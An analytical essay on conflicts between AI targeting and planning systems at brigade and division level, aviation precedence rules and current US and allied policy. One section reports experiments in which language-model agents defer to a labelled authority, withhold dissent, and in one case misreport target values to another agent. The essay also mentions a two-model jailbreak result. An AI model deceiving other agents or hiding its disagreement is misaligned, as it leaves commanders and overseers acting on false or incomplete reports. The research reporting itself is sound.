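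Two systems can produce the same probability estimate and still recommend opposite actions because their objectives differ. Suppose both put the probability that the target is a launcher rather than a truck at 0.7. On the invented scale used for the drone, the division's system scores a destroyed launcher as +10 and a destroyed truck as −20, so the expected value of firing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. The brigade has to live beside the town afterwards, so its system scores a destroyed truck as −30, and the expected value falls to −2. The division's system recommends firing when the probability is above about 0.67, and the brigade's when it is above 0.75. More footage might move the estimate out of the range where the recommendations differ, but the commanders would learn more by comparing the values they gave their systems.

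Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that teams looking at the same data can reach incompatible conclusions because their assumptions, authorities and incentives differ, and that AI can speed up the divergence. He does not test this experimentally, but the arithmetic above shows that small differences can be enough to produce conflicting conclusions.

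Different models will often give different answers, and the same model may do so when run twice. Richard and colleagues imagine two staffs who give one planning system identical inputs and get different plans, though no one has made a mistake. They also cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. A disagreement between echelons may therefore be partly due to chance. If the division's system recommended the strike in only six runs out of ten, its commander would have a much weaker case for it.

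Finally, the systems may interpret the same commander's intent differently. If the intent is to protect the town from rockets, one system may prioritize destroying launchers and another keeping civilians alive, including truck drivers. The Cove describes a hypothetical AI agent that trains beside one battlegroup commander for years and checks the commander's draft intent against orders from above. If that commander is killed, the successor inherits an agent that learned to interpret intent from the previous commander.

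These military cases are all illustrations. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices drawn from 26 documents and interviewed about a dozen experts, but did no testing of their own. Some of the work they cite is experimental, though not military. In one 2024 experiment, an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3 percent of the time by attacking either model alone. This is decent evidence that testing two systems separately reveals little about how they behave together, but it doesn't show how often two command systems would conflict.

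### When agreement misleads

A commander would naturally be reassured if both systems called the vehicle a launcher. Their agreement justifies less reassurance if both could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

If two systems each misclassify one vehicle in ten and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle once in a hundred. If half of each system's errors come from a satellite feed that both use, they will be wrong together about five times in a hundred. A shared model can have the same effect. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system cannot reveal, and they suggest buying from more than one supplier.

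A force that follows that advice and uses varied systems will have more disagreements to settle, many of them pointless. Giving every echelon the same model will reduce disagreements, but the force will also get less warning when the model is wrong.

Agreement between levels can also be circular. The brigade's system reports a possible launcher, and the division's system adds the report to its picture. The division's assessment then returns to the brigade, where it looks like independent confirmation. The Patriot crew in 2003 made a similar mistake within one battery when they counted the Tornado's silence as evidence twice. Richard and colleagues describe how errors gain authority with each agent that relays them.

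### Whether subordinate agents object

Systems may also agree because one deferred to the other. Several experiments published in 2026 are relevant, but all used language-model agents and none took place in a military setting.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that when they labelled one agent an authority, the agents after it consistently abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that agents with lower status complied more often with requests they should have refused. One of those requests was to tell a dirty joke, which is far less serious than an order to carry out an unlawful strike.

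Rank also affects the senior agent. According to *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a more capable model deferred less when told it was senior, even to partners who might have had valuable information. Status unrelated to the task had less influence on models than it has on people. Seniority can also affect how much reasoning an agent shares, and a subordinate has little to object to if it never sees its superior's reasoning. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compared visible leader agents with coordinating agents hidden from their workers. In an exploratory analysis, the leaders spoke more than their workers, while the hidden coordinators spoke less and did far more of their deliberating in private.

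Other results are less clear. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which a prompt that set up a hierarchy changed little. In separate tests, groups of agents failed to combine evidence that each agent held privately. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a study of manager agents that can send work back, calls the direct evidence on such teams contradictory. In one earlier experiment it cites, teams without a manager did better on four reasoning tasks. In another, the best arrangement depended on the agents' traits.

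The most precise measurements come from groups of equals. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents in each round for a public answer and, separately, a private one. They counted an agent as withholding dissent if its private answer had differed from the majority's but it publicly gave the majority's answer.

Call the share of dissent that agents withhold *w*. Let *a* be the share of those cases in which the agent also adopts the majority's answer in private. Let *g* be the net rate at which open dissent moves agents towards the correct answer. In the model Mansuri and colleagues built, a small minority with the right answer grows only if

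(1 − *w*)*g* > *wa*, or *w* < *g*/(*g* + *a*).

With the paper's illustrative values of *g* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. A group that starts out wrong can recover if its agents voice at least about 45% of their disagreements.

In experiments with nine language models, discussion helped less as withholding rose further above each group's limit, as predicted. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. An army that instructs its agents to support the commander's plan should probably expect a similar increase. Honesty was not enough, because models that reason at length before answering also adopted the majority's view more readily in private. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

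The formula applies only when each agent sees at least three others, so it cannot predict what one brigade system would do when facing one division system. But it shows why an agent's public agreement may be worth very little. *Silent Dissent* (2026) supports this with the finding that agents that gave in to a majority still internally represented the premise of their original answer. This does not prove that they still believed that premise, and the other group members were scripts that repeated a single sentence. A monitor might one day detect hidden dissent, although the hidden answers were mostly no more accurate than the stated ones.

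A subordinate agent can also pass on false information instead of objecting or deferring. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues gave one drone agent a full map and had it report target values to a second agent. Both were instructed to maximise the team's score first and their own second. The first agent misreported 72 of 128 values, usually by small amounts, and steered the better squares to itself. The researchers had given it a motive, so this is not evidence that agents mislead each other without one, but a brigade system built to favour its own unit's needs would also have a motive.

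On this evidence, a commander should give little weight to a subordinate system's agreement unless it reached its answer before it saw the superior's.

### How a disagreement becomes conflicting action

Suppose the brigade's objection does reach the division commander, who has already ordered the strike. The commander sees the drone footage and cancels the strike, but it could still happen in several ways.

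A cancelled order may remain in force in some systems. The division's planning agent may record the cancellation while the system that assigns targets to the guns keeps its copy of the order. Richard and colleagues review research that found that agents can keep both old and updated memories without being able to tell which is authoritative, and that corrections often fail to reach every subagent. Ideally, an agent that noticed the conflict would ask for clarification, but the agents that Huang and colleagues tested tended to keep following outdated instructions.

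Huang and colleagues also found that agents did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. They followed very clear instructions well and adapted sensibly to very vague ones, but partial instructions clashed with their attempts to adapt. This is awkward for mission command, which deliberately gives partial instructions.

Two authorities may each believe that the decision is theirs. The brigade commander believes he controls everything inside the brigade's area, while the division's operations section believes it controls all rocket launchers. Nobody notices the overlap until a launcher appears in the brigade's area. In the coalition scenario, engineers treat connecting a national system to the coalition network as a technical step, but the connection changes who communicates with whom, and no national authority has approved that change. The country's red-card holder cannot block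 the change if nobody tells them about it.

A cancellation can also come too late. If the guns fire at 10:41:30 and the cancellation arrives 20 seconds later, the shells are already in the air. Other actions may also depend on the strike. A supply convoy may have set off because its commander expected the launcher to be gone, and cancelling the strike does not stop the convoy. Richard and colleagues describe proposals for tracing and repairing everything that followed from a withdrawn instruction. Restoring the whole system to an earlier state is simpler, but discards any information the system has gathered since.

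A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive a cancellation. For example, an armed drone leaves with a valid strike order, the enemy jams its radio, and the division then cancels the strike. The division's log no longer lists a planned strike, but the drone still has the order in memory as current. Unless the order had an expiry time, nothing aboard the drone indicates that it was cancelled.

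### The Überlingen collision

The closest real case comes from civil aviation. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona was on a crossing path with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and Swiss air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for them.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft from their transponder signals. TCAS first warns the crew of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, which directs them to climb or descend. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

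| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. An instructor in the cockpit tells the pilot flying to go down. |
| 36 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev is already starting down, and the Boeing follows its advisory about two seconds later. |
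| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is directing a climb. The instructor answers, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, then reports the other aircraft on the right. It is on the left. |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the controls forward again. |
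| 22 | TCAS directs the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich. |
| 8 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb faster. It keeps descending. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people aboard die. |

Either set of directions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller had not told the Boeing to change height, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. TCAS did not account for the controller's instruction, and the Boeing's crew did not tell Zurich about their advisory until 23 seconds after it came.

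The Tupolev's crew had reasons to trust the controller, who spoke first, sounded certain, and was responsible for all the traffic around them. The rules did not clearly require them to do otherwise. BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. BFU also blamed the controller's late reaction and management, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

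The copilot also dissented within the crew. He called out the advisory twice, but he was sitting behind the commander and had no official role on the flight. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor. BFU considered the instructor to be in command and did not list this confusion among the causes.

### Why the precedence rule worked

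According to FlightGlobal, BFU concluded that the design of TCAS requires pilots to follow an advisory, even against a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets these rules, then clarified its procedures. A pilot must now follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller stops directing that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

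The rule suits its task for several reasons. The task is very narrow, since TCAS only has to keep aircraft apart for less than a minute, and everyone involved wants that. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one directs a climb and the other a descent. Crews have no time for discussion, which took several of the Tupolev crew's 36 seconds. A mistaken advisory usually causes only a brief change of height. Each crew can also expect the other to follow the same rule.

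The rule ranks the machine above the controller only from the advisory until the conflict has passed. Controllers direct the aircraft before and after that. The rule has not eliminated the problem. Swiss investigators later examined a near-collision in which a crew began to follow an advisory and then switched to the controller's instructions. The controller had entered one altitude in the control system and given the crew a different one by radio, so even a single authority had issued two versions of its direction.

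### How far the rule carries over to force

The nearest military equivalent is keeping friendly aircraft and drones from colliding in crowded airspace. The task and timescale are much the same, and both craft can carry equipment that coordinates their movements. A rule giving this equipment precedence over a distant headquarters would probably work well.

Defence against an incoming missile has the same short timescale, but somebody first has to establish that the object is a missile. TCAS works with aircraft that broadcast their identity and height, while an air-defence system often has to infer both. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 followed a system that had misclassified the aircraft, so a rule requiring them to follow it would not have saved the aircraft. Giving the system precedence can still be reasonable for a ship under attack, because waiting may be fatal, but a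 mistaken engagement is much worse than a needless climb.

Almost none of the conditions hold for the strike on the suspected launcher. The commanders have minutes rather than seconds. Nobody designed the two systems' recommendations to fit together, and the systems may weigh civilian deaths differently. An enemy who learns which system takes precedence can try to deceive it, perhaps by disguising a launcher as a truck. If the division's system took precedence, the brigade would have to fire at the vehicle even though its own footage showed people loading it with vegetables.

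The brigade's system is closer to the target, but that may not justify giving it precedence. TCAS benefits from being closer to the danger than a controller on the ground because it measures something simple, the distance and height of a cooperating aircraft. A vehicle's purpose may depend on intelligence that no drone can collect.

Military systems can still borrow the aviation practice of deciding in advance whose direction counts during a short, defined period, and having the other level stop issuing directions until it ends. A rule that a hold from either level takes precedence for one minute would be closer to the aviation rule than always favouring one level's system. Both levels would at least be doing the same thing, although a real launcher could fire during that minute.

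## What present rules require and what they leave open

An armed force that wanted a hold from either level to take precedence for one minute would have to write that into a directive, its doctrine or its rules of engagement. The public American and allied texts cover in some detail who must be able to control a weapon, but they contain very little about what should happen when a person and an AI system disagree, and almost nothing about disagreements between two AI systems.

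### Directive 3000.09

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its best-known sentence requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This duty concerns the weapon's design, which must allow judgment, so a commander who fires without thinking does not breach it. A separate clause requires anyone who authorises or operates the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not define what level of judgment is "appropriate", and US officials say it varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without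 further intervention once someone has activated it, and the Pentagon may field such weapons if they pass a review.

In that review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. A section of the 2026 U.S. defence authorisation act, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, now requires that Congress be notified of waivers.

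Some weapons are exempt from the review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, where a slow response could be fatal. This exemption seems to cover the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

One clause in the directive comes close to a rule on disagreement. It requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, the required default action is to stop or to get further input from the operator before continuing.

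Suppose the brigade's armed drone has an order to destroy the vehicle at a crossroads before 11:00. If the vehicle drives out of the area, the drone must stop or ask. If it stays and the brigade's other system classifies it as a truck, the drone is still within its time and area limits, so the rule does not clearly apply. A lawyer could argue that hitting a truck falls outside the commander's intention to hit a launcher. But the drone would first have to receive the other system's classification and treat it as a reason to stop, and the directive doesn't require either.

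The directive doesn't favour holding fire in general, either. Under its definition of failure, minimising the risk of failure does not mean never engaging targets.

A bigger limitation is that the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapon systems. In the strike example, it covers the armed drone but not the small camera drones, and probably not the division's software that recommended the strike. It does cover ranking and cueing targets when these are functions of a weapon, so someone could argue that the software and the guns form one system, but this would be hard to argue for a stand-alone planning tool. The directive therefore applies much more easily when an operator disagrees with what a weapon does than when a staff disagrees with a recommendation.

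The planning software comes under softer guidance, mainly six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets appear in a memo and not a department instruction.

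Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. But unless someone monitors a system in use, nobody can count how often people override it or how often they were right to.

### Orders and doctrine from 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). President Trump's June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency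 head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

These provisions resolve disputes like the one between the government and Anthropic in the government's favour. They do much less to address a refusal that comes from a model's training. The memorandum calls for "steerable" systems, meaning ones whose internal behaviour people can shape towards given objectives, so at most it treats such refusals as something for engineers to remove beforehand. It gives no instructions to an officer whose model declines a request during an operation.

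The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. An AI system therefore has no place in the chain, so it can't give an order and has no rank from which to object to one.

The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April is the document most likely to contain rules on rejecting a recommended target. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed it, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter of the doctrine, on the future, describes current practice as human in the loop, where a person initiates actions. It then envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems.

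That would put officers on the loop, so an officer with doubts would have to step in before the weapon fires. The chapter describes a possible future, not a current rule, but that prospect makes the missing procedures more important.

The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. According to the document, AI will compare data about a target from several platforms to check that the information is correct. Bloomberg's account includes nothing about what a staff should do when those data conflict, as they do in the strike example.

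### Whether the human-judgment rule survives

The presidential memorandum signed on 5 June gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires him to review it every year after that. No new directive had appeared publicly by early December.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has issued other guidance on autonomy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for creating a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned weapons by October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover its first commander, career fields in robotics and talks with Congress, but not the directive. The Pentagon may have finished a rewrite of the directive without publishing it, but it could not easily hide one from Congress, because the law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence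 committees of any change within 30 days.

On the public texts, the human-judgment requirement still stands. The June memorandum neither repeats nor repeals it. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which it could do with or without the older wording on human judgment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, supports the principle. *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, quotes him as saying, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period." His remark, made at a conference, is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the update will keep the requirement.

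The rewrite could also change which systems the directive covers, even if that sentence stays the same. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions. A broader definition of a weapon system could bring targeting software under the directive, and a narrower one could exempt more weapons.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the update would prevent harm. One of his six questions covers friendly fire resulting from targeting recommendations by decision-support systems, which the directive mostly leaves out. None addresses what happens when an operator or a second system disagrees with such a recommendation.

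Congress could settle some of this by law but has not yet done so. On 17 November it still had to negotiate and pass the 2027 defence authorisation act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expects the act to be resolved together with the defence spending bill (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Only drafts of the act are available to compare with the directive.

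The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its action and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

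Those records would be an improvement because investigators could see what a system had concluded and when. But the draft's requirements on intervention are still written for one system and one operator, and do not cover a second system that disagrees. The office that would check whether the systems work as expected also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Even if Congress drops the provisions this year, they will probably return. They largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take over in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

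### NATO, Britain and Australia

America's allies use similar language, with small differences that could matter in a shared headquarters. The Cove compares the wording. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. British defence rules from November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British framework refers to "meaningful human control". In September 2025, 42 states endorsed meaningful human control at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Australia was not one of them, and The Cove describes its position at the talks as permissive.

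"Control" sounds stricter than "oversight". An officer who watches twenty engagements at once and can stop any of them arguably has oversight of all twenty, but it is harder to say the officer controls each one. Since British policy uses both phrases, the difference may not decide many cases. None of the phrases specifies which officer should be told that a system disagrees with an order, or how long that officer has to respond.

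NATO's principles require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, and the American directive includes nearly the same requirement. This helps when a system malfunctions, but the division's and the brigade's systems are both behaving as intended, so neither commander can cite a malfunction.

A coalition partner can also use its red card, but the red-card holder may not know that a recommendation came from another country's AI, or that a second system contradicted it. Gallego asked whether allies receive any briefings about autonomous weapons in their territory.

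### Nuclear weapons

The firmest promises governments have made about human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements that no court can enforce.

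The American position has since become less clear. The June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove humans from these nuclear decisions. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although its classified annex might.

The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed that prohibition in a separate bill.

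The draft is narrower than the 2022 promise because it leaves out the word "informing". Suppose an AI warning system reports five incoming missiles, as Petrov's satellites did, and the president has a few minutes to respond. The president's decision would satisfy the American draft even if everything the president knew about the attack came from the software. The 2022 promise would also keep a person involved in the warning, but it does not settle whether that person may withhold a warning they disbelieve, or whether the president would hear about their doubts.

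### Six questions for each text

The table compares these texts on six questions. A dash means the published text, or the published account of it, contains no answer.

| Text | May the AI's objection go on record? | Who must receive it? | By when must someone answer? | Who may overrule it? | What happens meanwhile? | What goes in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | – | The operator, if a weapon cannot keep within its limits and asks | – | The operator, by giving further input | The weapon stops, or asks before continuing | Data that staff can audit, with no list of entries |
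| January order, as reported | – | – | – | The government, if a supplier objects to a lawful use | – | – |
| April targeting doctrine, as reported | – | – | – | The commander | – | – |
| June memorandum | – | – | – | People in the chain of command | – | – |
| Senate committee's draft | – | The operator, through monitoring data | – | The operator, by intervening or taking manual control | – | Target-selection data and logic, failures and near misses |
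| NATO, British and Australian standards | – | – | – | A responsible person | – | Traceable methods, in general terms (NATO) |
| Nuclear commitments | – | – | – | A person | – | – |

Some of these answers are inferences. No text specifically mentions overruling an AI's objection, but each gives a person the final say. Who has the final say is the only question with an answer in every row. No text sets a deadline for a reply.

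The rules marked with a dash under the first question do not forbid a record. A brigade could log every warning its system produces, and the directive's requirement for auditable technology would support the practice for weapons. But a brigade that deleted its planning software's warnings each evening would not clearly break any of these rules.

### Who answers for the decision afterwards

A commander answers to superiors for everything the unit does, whether or not it uses AI. Criminal guilt is narrower and depends on what a particular person knew and did.

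The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the June memorandum as preserving "clear lines of accountability" under the chain of command. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also describes accountability as resting with the chain of command rather than an outside regulator. However, the memorandum's own accountability clause holds commanders accountable only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Responsibility for a mistaken strike comes from older military law.

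If the brigade commander overrides the system's classification of a vehicle as a truck and fires, and the system was right, the commander is not guilty of a crime merely for being wrong. Courts judge such decisions on the information reasonably available at the time. The best-known precedent is the case of General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him.

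The AI's warning is part of the information available, and the weight it should have been given depends on how often the system is right. For example, the other evidence might make it 80 percent likely that the vehicle is a launcher, and the system might recognise 90 percent of trucks.

- If the system mistakes 10 percent of launchers for trucks, its warning raises the chance of a truck from 20 percent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent.
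- If it mistakes 60 percent of launchers for trucks, the chance rises only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent.

Firing looks reckless in the first case and easier to defend, though still risky, in the second. An investigator who lacks the system's error rates cannot tell which case it was. The directive requires the Pentagon to set standards for collecting such data on weapons in use, but this requirement does not cover planning software.

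Courts also differ on how much fault a conviction requires. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who dismissed the warning might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Rome Statute. An American court-martial could consider a lesser charge, such as dereliction of duty.

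If the division commander adopts the AI's recommendation and orders the strike, the order is legally like any other. A subordinate who obeys it has the usual defence of obedience, with the usual limits.

The harder case is a subordinate who mistakes a machine's recommendation for an order. The defence of obedience depends on an order from a superior, and under the June memorandum's definition no AI system can be a superior. The subordinate would probably have to argue a mistake of fact instead, claiming an honest and reasonable belief that a commander had given the order. A message on the usual channel in the usual format would support that claim.

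An operator who commands a drone to fire has not disobeyed anyone if its system withholds fire, since disobedience requires a choice. The operator could still be at fault for choosing the wrong settings, ignoring a known defect or failing to report that the drone did not fire. If the launcher it was meant to strike then kills friendly soldiers, the cause may be a confidence threshold that an engineer proposed and a senior official approved years before. Both the engineer and the official can say, perhaps truthfully, that the threshold was reasonable on average.

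Suing the manufacturer is unlikely to help. Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. States can compensate victims even when no individual is guilty, but a payment does not establish which person or system made the error.

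Another doctrine, command responsibility, makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished. It fits AI badly because a machine cannot commit a crime. If a drone itself classifies civilians as targets and kills them, prosecutors would have to show what the commander personally did wrong, such as using the drone where it was known to fail.

In February 2026, American forces mistook a girls' school in Iran for a military target and struck it, killing more than 100 people. The Hindustan Times also reported that an AI targeting system had played a part in planning the strike and that the United States had not released its findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot know whether the system proposed the school as a target, whether anyone objected, or who heard the objection.

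### The case for leaving it to the commander

Critics of the rules have some support inside military institutions. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, calls Directive 3000.09 good and necessary but insufficient in scope and depth, mainly because AI has advanced since the Pentagon wrote it. That criticism doesn't show that the Pentagon needs a procedure for disagreement in particular.

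There is a serious case that an AI system's objection needs no formal procedure. Every text in the table leaves the decision to a person, and the commander makes it. An AI system has no career to risk and no duty of its own, so it has no standing to dissent, and its objection is an instrument reading. Officers already know how to weigh conflicting instruments and choose between them. More procedure also takes time that a crew under attack does not have. Captain Rogers had perhaps a minute, and he should not have had to spend it answering a formal objection.

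Giving a machine's objections formal status could even weaken human control. If every override of an AI warning produced a document that a prosecutor might read, cautious officers would stop overriding the warnings. The machine would then have something close to a veto, which no one had authorized. Michael adds that the American military still relies more on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation than on AI to develop targets. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the issue is less urgent than critics suggest.

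Most of this is correct. It refutes the ideas that an AI should have a right to dissent and that a commander should have to answer it in writing before firing.

The comparison with instruments supports this view less than it appears to. TCAS is also an instrument, and regulators gave it no right to dissent. But after the Überlingen collision, they told pilots in advance whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted, which saved time in the cockpit.

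A commander can also act only on disagreements that reach them. People on USS Sides had correctly identified the airliner, but nobody told Rogers, so his authority to hold fire made no difference. The same happens if the brigade's system marks the vehicle as a truck on a screen that the division commander never sees. No public text requires anyone to pass that identification on.

Command authority also does not determine what the drone and the guns do while the commanders are still talking. The weapons will then follow whatever default somebody gave them. The directive sets a default for a weapon that cannot keep within its limits, but not for one whose order is in dispute.

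The objection about time is a weak argument against keeping records, since software can save a warning, when it was issued and the officer's decision without anyone filling in a form. The worry that officers will defer to the machine to protect themselves is a stronger argument. This risk is greatest with a log that keeps the machine's warning but leaves out the officer's reasons, because an investigator would then see only an ignored warning and a bad result.

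The public rules settle who decides, but they do not ensure that the person deciding hears about the disagreement in time, that the weapons wait or proceed by a known default, or that anyone can later find out what happened. Existing rules are inadequate in these respects, but the broader claim that they are inadequate because they give AI no voice is wrong.

### What classified procedures may contain

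Many of the rules a brigade follows in war are not public. Rules of engagement are often classified, and units keep standing procedures of their own. The June memorandum provides for a classified annex. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

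The dashes in the table are therefore weak evidence about what happens in an operations room. A force would leave it to lower-level procedures to specify who receives a warning and who may halt a fire mission. American artillery units already have such a procedure, and it works well between people. Anyone who sees something unsafe can call "check firing", and the guns stop. A classified instruction may well extend this procedure to warnings from an AI system.

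Secrecy cannot explain all the gaps in the rules, though. The directive publicly and explicitly excludes systems that are not weapons. A classified rule could cover planning software, but it would be separate from the directive. The three officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems worked inside the projects, so if a classified rule required monitoring, they had apparently not heard of it. The April doctrine calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them, even though its writers had access to classified guidance.

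Allies have a further problem, because a British officer attached to the division can follow an American procedure only if someone has shared it. If the brigade in the strike example were British, the Americans might have a good classified rule for handling its objection, but the brigade might never learn where to send the objection.

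## Settling a disagreement before time runs out

A brigade that knows where to send its objection still needs an answer before the vehicle drives off. In a workable procedure, the objector states the grounds for the objection, and one named person decides by a deadline. If the deadline passes without a decision, every weapon follows a default action that the commander chose beforehand. Someone then cancels the losing instruction in every system that holds it, and the software records the reasons. Armed forces already do each of these things in some setting, but doing all of them within a few minutes is harder.

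### What the objection is about

An objection can concern the facts, the law, the commander's intent or feasibility. The objector should say which, because each needs a different person or different evidence to settle it.

In the strike example, the brigade's AI disputes the facts when it classifies the vehicle as a truck, and better footage could settle that. If the vehicle were a launcher parked against a hospital wall, the objection would be a legal one, and the division's lawyer would need to see it. If the commander were keeping the guns silent to hide them from the enemy, firing would conflict with that intent, and only the commander could say whether the launcher was worth revealing them. If a ridge stood between the guns and the crossroads, a gunner with a map could work out in seconds whether the shells would clear it.

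Feasibility objections may well be common when a language model writes the plan. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, says that such models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and are therefore poor at developing courses of action. A staff can reject an unworkable route without questioning the intelligence behind the plan, and the division can then fix the route without reconsidering the target.

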